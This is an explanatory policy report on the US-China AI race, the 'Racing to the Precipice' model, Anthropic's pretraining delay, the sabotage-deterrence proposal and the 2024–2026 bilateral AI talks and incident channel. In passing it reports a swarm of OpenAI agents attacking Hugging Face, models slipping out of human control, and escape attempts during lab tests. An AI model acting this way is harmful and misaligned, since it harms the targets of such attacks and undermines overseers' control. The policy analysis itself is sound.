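Countries that use Chinese open models depend on Chinese companies for new ones. Models they have already downloaded would keep working if those companies stopped publishing, but would quickly lose value. Most countries also need Nvidia's chips to run Chinese models at scale, so an open model frees them from their model supplier but not from their chip supplier.

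In September 2026, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the Security Council a practical argument for open models. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer. When his staff tried to use closed American models to defend it, those models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead.

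## The argument that slowing down would let China win

American officials who oppose limits on AI development usually point to China. President Trump did so in September 2026 when he refused new curbs on AI companies, and some executives who want a slowdown accept part of his reasoning. The argument has four premises:

1. The first country to build very capable AI gains a lasting advantage.
2. China is trying to be first.
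3. If the United States held back, China would not.
4. American restraint would therefore cost more in lost power than it would save in avoided accidents.

The evidence for the first two is mixed. Much depends on the third, which is the hardest to test because neither country has yet held back in a way the other could match.

### Trump's refusal

The September dispute began when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and then seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser,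 McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google backed a coordinated slowdown the same day.

Trump answered the next day, during a trip to Ireland. He said "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He also worried about giving up America's edge over China and thought winning would help deal with the risks (*While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that China would gain most from a slowdown (*Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*, 2026). Ten days later, before meeting Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026).

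Amodei shares Trump's fear of a Chinese lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead for safety. Altman wrote more bluntly, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (quoted in ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

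Some Chinese engineers reason the same way about America. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that holding back would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

### A model of the race

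*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when each competitor thinks like this. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

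A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. If $e$ is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when $\mu$ is large, but a team can win by cutting corners on safety when $\mu$ is small.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all teams choose the same $s$, each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in a rival's place is worth $se$ to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$ in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

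$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, every team takes full precautions.

In a race between two teams, the United States and China, with $\mu = 1$, both start at full safety. If one cut its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 59.5%.

| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to each team if both stay fully safe | 0.50 | 0.75 |
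| Value to a team that alone cuts to 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Where they end up | Both cut to 0.5 | Neither cuts |
| Chance of disaster | 50% | 0% |

With an enmity of 1, a team benefits from cutting safety, so the other team cuts too, and they continue until both reach a safety level of 0.5. Each then has a 25% chance of being first with a safe AI, compared with 50% if both had stayed careful, so the race leaves both worse off even by their own hostile standards. With an enmity of 0.5, a team does not benefit from cutting safety, because it would put at risk an outcome it finds tolerable.

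Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more about one another. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | $\mu$ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

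Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but extra teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win. The danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. Public tests let American and Chinese companies follow each other's progress closely, so the real race is probably closest to the last column.

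Nobody has measured $\mu$ or $e$ for the two countries, so the percentages are only illustrations. The model also has a single prize and a single round, and it assumes that greater safety always means slower development. In practice, a company can earn a lot of money in second place, and customers will pay for an AI system that does what they ask.

### Does the winner keep its lead?

A small lead matters most if AI can improve itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. At double speed, a six-month lead is worth what used to be a year of progress, and the leading company might pull further away.

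Jeffrey Ding, who analysed China's 2017 AI plan, doubts that being first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies. Germany led in chemistry in the late 19th century, but the United States overtook its rivals partly by training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools from industry to industry. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American firms made wider use of computers.

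Ding thinks that China is weaker at spreading new technology than its inventions suggest. In a 2023 article, he sorted the indicators in a global innovation ranking into two groups. China's average rank was about 14th for producing innovations and 47th for spreading them. If he is right, slower progress at the frontier of AI would do the United States little harm as long as its companies kept adopting the technology.

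The best reply to Ding is that AI may spread differently from electricity. American factories took about four decades after the first power stations opened to reorganise around electric motors, because managers had to rebuild plants and retrain workers. An AI agent that can do an engineer's job might reduce the need for trained engineers, whose supply Ding treats as the bottleneck. Some military advantages, such as the ability to find software flaws with Anthropic's Mythos, also don't require wide adoption.

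But even that advantage may have been brief, since open-weight models are only months behind in cyber skills. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small lead in models would become military domination, when factories, energy and alliances also matter. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Bauschard also points out that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh everything else, the United States might not be able to control it, and building an unsafe AI first would give nobody an advantage.

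### Is China in the same race?

China's main AI programme, the State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025, promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its headline targets are for how widely people use AI devices and agents. The plan sets no date for building an AI that matches or surpasses people.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence (in the older sense of AI far more capable than people) in order to dominate the world. He argued that Americans who made this claim were using it to oppose regulation, and that it could come true if Chinese leaders believed the United States was racing against them. In an earlier paper with Stephen Cave, he warned that talk of a race does harm even if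 there is no race, because it makes people less willing to discuss safety or share what they learn. There is some precedent for his worry, since American plans had already influenced Chinese ones by 2017.

However, Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek's goal is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate aim in September 2025. The Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to general AI as early as 2023. China may also emphasize applications partly because it is short of chips, and that emphasis could change if the shortage ended. A secret state project is possible, but it would have to take a large share of China's compute, which Chinese companies are already short of. The second premise is therefore true of some Chinese companies but unproven for the state.

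Chinese officials have become more open about the dangers of AI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought risks China had never faced. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned of an "intelligence explosion" that might threaten humanity's survival. It also described signs that the most advanced models were already slipping out of human control. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, knew of no stronger language on the subject in such an authoritative publication.

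The essay appeared in a party journal and is not government policy, and both sides of the argument can cite it. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion has reason to want limits, but also reason to try to get there before its rivals. The essay does weaken the claim that nobody in Beijing takes the danger seriously, which Americans sometimes offer as proof that China would never slow down.

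### Would China match American restraint?

In the two-team example, the effect of an American slowdown depends heavily on China's response. Suppose enmity is 1, both teams have cut safety to 0.5, and the United States returns to full safety. If China stays at 0.5, America's chance of being first with a safe AI falls from 25% to 12.5%. Opponents of a slowdown fear this outcome.

But a team with a slower rival no longer needs to take such large risks. China's best reply in the model is to raise its safety to about 0.82. It would then win two races out of three, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 12%. America's chance of being first with a safe AI would rise to 33%. Both countries would do better than in the race, even though each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster.

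This result requires China to see the American commitment and believe it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommends a similar approach for the real world. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

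China's first response to a slowdown proposal was hostile. Amodei's September essay proposed a slowdown but also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the use of foreign data centres. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The reaction shows that China dislikes being asked to slow down while the United States tries to keep it behind, but leaves open how China would answer an offer that treated both countries alike.

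In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), Peter Salib argues that China will not agree to any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual agreement. The weakness of this plan is that China can threaten trade too, as it did with rare earths in 2025.

Xi sounded more willing than Trump to accept limits on AI when they met in September. He said that AI must stay "always under human control", while Trump argued for unfettered development, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Xi gave up nothing by saying this, and the country that is behind has more to gain from limits on the one ahead. The two governments have since agreed to keep talking about AI risks, but neither has promised to slow down.

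American AI workers raised the same problem in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, because none yet exist. Without a way to check, each side would have to trust that the other was holding back.

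### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain a rival without trusting it. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chairman of Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it could produce an AI capable of dominating that power or escaping control. If every government expects this, none gains by racing for sole control.

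They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. The threats would escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Agents or hackers secretly damage it, for instance by corrupting a training run.
3. The state openly attacks data centres or their power supply with cyber weapons.
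4. It bombs them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to agree in advance on what would provoke each step, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. They also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to make more chips in the United States.

If the threat worked, it would undermine the first premise, since a country could not gain a lasting advantage from a project that others would wreck. It would also provide a reason to expect Chinese restraint that did not depend on trust. Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf in 2026 showed that parts of the threat are feasible.

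Critics doubt that the threat would stop a determined state. A training run for a dangerous model looks much like any other from outside, whereas a nuclear test is easy to detect, and a breakthrough in software might not require new facilities. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that the proposal lacked a clear line that states could recognise in time. Sabotage may also do too little, because engineers can keep copies of a model in several places and bombing a data centre does not destroy what they know.

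Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also argued that the sabotage policy could make war more likely. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate after an attack, so a government that waits loses little. Under the sabotage policy, a government must strike before its rival finishes its AI project, often on poor intelligence, and the rival may have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks has replied that deterrence often works without exact red lines, because a government that is unsure what will provoke an attack has reason to be careful.

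The two countries are also not equally exposed to sabotage. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, which gives China more targets, but American companies have had models that are better at hacking. The inspections could also increase risk-taking, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know each other's capabilities often take more risks. The deterrence plan depends on states having this knowledge. More openness might therefore help only if the threat of sabotage, or an agreement, already stopped the leader from cutting back on safety to stay ahead.

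### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to make sure the model behaves as intended. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones.

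Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6–12 months. Losing six weeks would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he answered the fear of China by arguing that the United States has other ways to hold it back and has room for reasonable precautions. He also supported the three bills on chips and chipmaking machines in the annual defence bill.

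Anthropic would probably lose much less than six weeks of its lead, because its researchers are still working. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, modelled the delay and found it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to study waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that researchers who cannot use the newest AI model keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

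| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

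The waiting periods would have these effects only if companies kept observing them as AI progress accelerated. The two sets of estimates also rely on the same model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

If the estimate of two to three days is right, the delay used up less than 2% of Anthropic's six-month lead. This counts against the fourth premise, at least for small amounts of restraint. Security work may also protect the lead, because a thief who copied the parameters would have the finished model at once. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. They argued that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds AI and 60% when others do, leaving the race makes a bad outcome more likely. That reasoning applies much less to a few weeks' delay by a company that stays in front.

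The main complaint about the delay is that it is too short. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, but none of the measures in the table would add nearly that much time. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, and would therefore require an agreement with China. If he is right, the United States cannot make AI safe either by racing or by slowing down only as much as its lead allows.

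Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Another commenter asked whether the company had simply reached a natural break between training runs. The evaluators it has begun to admit could check this, and Chinese companies would need similar evidence before treating an American delay as a reason to slow down. Anthropic explained its delay by citing its own standards and did not offer it to China as part of a reciprocal deal.

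## Talks between the two governments, 2024–2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Their presidents have since discussed the subject in Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Both governments have put three main results in writing: humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the two sides will hold a dialogue on AI, and they will set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither has accepted a limit on how fast or how far its companies may develop the technology.

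Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the presidents also agreed in Shenzhen that humans must be involved in major military actions. That would be the broadest military commitment so far, but neither government has published it.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What is in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised the misuse of AI, including by China | Protested against American restrictions | Separate statements, no agreement |
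| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | The nuclear sentence, in both accounts |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent announced talks on AI | The presidents agreed to a dialogue between governments | China's confirmation of the dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue" and an incident channel | Both items, in almost the same words |
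| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" (Trump); humans involved in major military action (Bessent) | Xi called for more coordination on AI safety | Xi's remarks; nothing on military use |

### Geneva and Lima

At a meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold the Geneva talks. Xi and his foreign minister appeared convinced that the two governments needed a "red phone" for AI emergencies, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Americans sent a large delegation to Geneva, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. Four people who attended recalled that the Chinese side dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic.

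After the first round of talks, the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected sternly to American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. In August 2024, the two governments discussed holding a second round at a suitable time, but Biden left office before it happened.

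Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The presidents also promised to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Britain, France and the United States had already made the nuclear commitment in 2022, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to do the same.

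### What the nuclear statement leaves out

The Lima promise covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Neither government was known to want to give that decision to a machine, so neither had to give up much to make the promise. It is not a treaty, and it doesn't define "human control" or provide any way to check compliance.

It also leaves out the warning systems that alert leaders to an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, caused by sunlight on clouds. If an AI system made a similar mistake today and a president acted on it, a human would still have made the decision to launch. This matters more when leaders have only minutes to react, and the Pentagon thinks China is building the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack.

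The sentence also does not cover advice to commanders. A program could estimate an enemy's intentions, rank the possible responses and recommend one. Its users might have no time to examine its reasoning, and might trust the program because it had been right in exercises. The "command brain" that Chinese military researchers hope to build would give this kind of advice, though for war in general.

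Conventional weapons are the third gap. An autonomous drone could sink a submarine that carries nuclear missiles, or destroy a radar that detects such missiles. The country attacked might then fear that it was about to lose its nuclear forces, even though no machine had decided to use a nuclear weapon.

American policy documents go further than the Lima wording, using language China has not accepted. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover warning and advice, and "executing" covers carrying out the order.

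Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. It wants the two sides to consider the possible benefits too, and to look for red lines both can accept. AI might help a warning centre recognise a false alarm, for example. One possible red line would be to require that a separate sensor and a human analyst confirm any alarm from an AI system before it reaches a leader.

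### Beijing and Washington

Official AI talks lapsed when Trump returned to office. Some Chinese experts wanted to revive them, including Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who called for this at Davos in January 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent announced the agreement, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun then confirmed it on 19 May, according to Malay Mail (2026). Guo's statement, as published in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no date or agenda.

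Diplomats had led the Chinese side at the Geneva talks, but after the Beijing meeting the two countries' trade negotiators handled most of the coordination on AI, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University. Trade negotiators meet often and have dependable contacts. Fudan's analysts also expected the arrangement to shift the talks towards export controls.

By July the two governments were planning AI talks before Xi's September visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators suspected Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI.

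Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the session in New York a few days before the summit, as part of their trade talks. Chinese officials called the exchanges candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the session the countries' first AI dialogue, Roytburg reports, but it was only the first since Trump's return to office. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

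The two governments' written statements of the summit's results are unusually similar. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and each provides for an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would be "by" November, while the Chinese government wrote "in" November. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses the term AI throughout.

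The two governments' accounts of what the presidents wanted differ much more, with each government attributing its own preference to the other. Hours before the meeting, Trump posted that China shared his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". According to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, China's foreign ministry then reported that Trump had said AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

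The Chinese foreign ministry told reporters afterwards that the dialogue was an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Washington was more guarded, with Michael Kratsios of the White House writing that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

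### Did the presidents agree on military AI in Shenzhen?

Bessent set out modest aims for the Shenzhen meeting in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two governments to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

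Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The meeting was friendly and included a brief hug, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and had talked about superintelligence without defining it. He did not say what the guardrails were.

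A day later, Bessent discussed the trip on CNBC and said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", AsiaOne reported. He added that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" and that no major operation should be launched without a human.

The first of these three versions covers every military decision involving AI. The second allows machines to act alone in minor actions, but Bessent didn't say what counts as "major". The third covers only the launch of an operation, so a general could order a thousand drones into battle and let them choose their own targets without a human approving each attack.

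The Chinese account contains none of this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no written statement from either side that mentioned the military agreement.

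Chinese officials may consider the commitment Bessent described part of Xi's general phrase, or they may not have agreed to anything so specific. There is a precedent from May, when the White House announced after the Beijing summit that both presidents wanted to denuclearise North Korea, but Chinese statements did not confirm this, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Bessent took part in the trip and probably described what he understood, but his account is much weaker evidence of a commitment than the Lima sentence, which both governments published.

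The agreement would change little at the Pentagon even if China confirmed it. American policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. A programme that met this standard would probably also comply with the agreement as Bessent described it, except on the strictest reading of his words.

### Military AI at international meetings

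Both countries have also dealt with military AI at three international summits on its responsible use.

| Summit | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Declaration | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

None of these texts is binding. The Seoul blueprint used the broader American wording, which called for human involvement in everything critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it and accepted the narrower Lima sentence two months later. China may have had other objections to the blueprint, but the timing suggests that human involvement in warning and advice was harder to agree on than human involvement in the final decision.

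By 2026 the United States had become more reluctant as well. In 2023 it had launched its own declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries joined but China did not. An early draft contained the nuclear language, but the Biden administration removed it before publication. In 2026 the Trump administration declined to sign the A Coruña declaration, which 35 of the 85 countries present signed.

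Autonomous weapons have a separate forum in Geneva, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. On 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the convention's members agreed to start drafting international rules, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

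China has long said that it would support a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it defines those weapons narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it described "unacceptable" weapons as those that are lethal, work without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can teach themselves to exceed what people expect. Few armies would want such weapons, so a ban limited to them would affect almost nothing that Chinese and American forces are building. Decisions in the Geneva talks need consensus, so either government can also block a stricter text.

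### How an incident channel could work

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that people have compared the new AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct link, a pair of teleprinters whose operators exchanged test messages every hour.

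The hotline proved useful in the Middle East war of 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the planes were going to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

An AI incident could be just as ambiguous. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, Chinese investigators would see an attack from American servers. Tsinghua CISS warns that governments could easily misread such incidents as deliberate escalation. The risk is realistic, since OpenAI's agents could have attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face.

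A working channel would probably involve four steps:

1. The company discovers that its agents are out of control, or that somebody has stolen its model, and tells its own government.
2. Officials decide whether the other country is in danger. If so, they send a short message saying what happened, when it began and which systems are at risk.
3. A duty officer in the other capital confirms receipt and warns the companies concerned. Leaders hold back from retaliating while specialists check the claim.
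4. Specialists on both sides exchange details, such as the agents' internet addresses, until the danger has passed.

The channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, since the published text creates a line but no duty to report. Washington and Moscow added duties later. In 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately about any accident or unexplained event that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to open permanently staffed centres for exchanging notices, and in 1988 they promised at least 24 hours' warning of long-range missile tests.

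The American and Chinese militaries already have telephone links, but China has sometimes refused to answer calls on them. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere. China had already broken off several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Regular contacts resumed only after the Woodside summit.

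American officials regard such lines as a safety measure, which both sides should use most when relations are bad. Chinese officials have often treated contact as part of the wider relationship, and suspended it to show displeasure. If they do the same with the AI channel, it could fail in the kind of crisis it is meant for. A written system between technical duty officers might be easier to keep open than calls between ministers, because answering a factual message is less of a political gesture.

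The two armed forces may also get firmer rules for crisis communication. After the Washington summit, China said they would conclude a memorandum on the subject "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Xinhua's report on Shenzhen does not mention the memorandum.

### What is still undefined

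The most basic gap is that the agreement does not make clear what counts as an "incident". The American proposal was about threats to national security, but the published agreement contains no such test. A cyberattack by runaway agents would probably qualify. It is much less clear whether a government should report a stolen model, a criminal's use of a chatbot to design a virus, or a model's attempt to escape during a laboratory test. An escape attempt might harm nobody, but it could be the most valuable warning for other developers.

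Responsibility for reporting incidents is also unsettled. Governments can pass on only what companies tell them, and companies have reasons to keep quiet about their failures. An unknown person in a third country could also use an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 for an attack without its developer, Moonshot, knowing about it, and Beijing might not accept that the incident was China's to report.

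Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about its own models, but nobody has specified how prompt they should be. Domestic reporting deadlines vary widely. A 2025 California law gives AI companies 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Chinese rules give network operators one to four hours to report major cyber incidents. A fast-moving AI agent could do most of its damage within any of these periods.

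Public statements also leave out who will staff the channel and what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It matters a great deal whether the recipient may ask questions, must keep the warning secret, and may still retaliate. A government that expects punishment for admitting a mistake will probably delay its warning.

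### Obstacles and possible answers

Verification is the hardest problem for any promise about military AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from a drone's hardware whether it needs a human's approval to attack, because that depends on its software. An operator could also change the setting after the inspectors left. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together" because both countries believe in AI's competitive value.

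Some promises are worth making even if they can't be verified. In 1998 the United States and China agreed not to aim nuclear missiles at each other. Neither could check that the other had complied, and either could have re-aimed its missiles within minutes, but the promise reduced the danger from an accidental launch if both kept it. The Lima sentence is similar, because each government has its own reasons to keep control of its nuclear weapons. According to Roytburg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries first agree on something they all want, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to check each other's promises.

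AI also fits badly into the old model of arms control. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that arms control dealt mainly with threats between states, while AI could also help terrorists or escape its makers' control. Competing private companies do most of the AI development in the United States, so a deal between governments would achieve little unless the companies take part.

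China would like to link safety talks to chips. In Geneva, its delegation complained about American restrictions, and looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington, Roytburg reports. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States should consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. In the same article, Paul Triolo doubts that safety talks can go well while Americans publicly blame Chinese progress on theft and loopholes.

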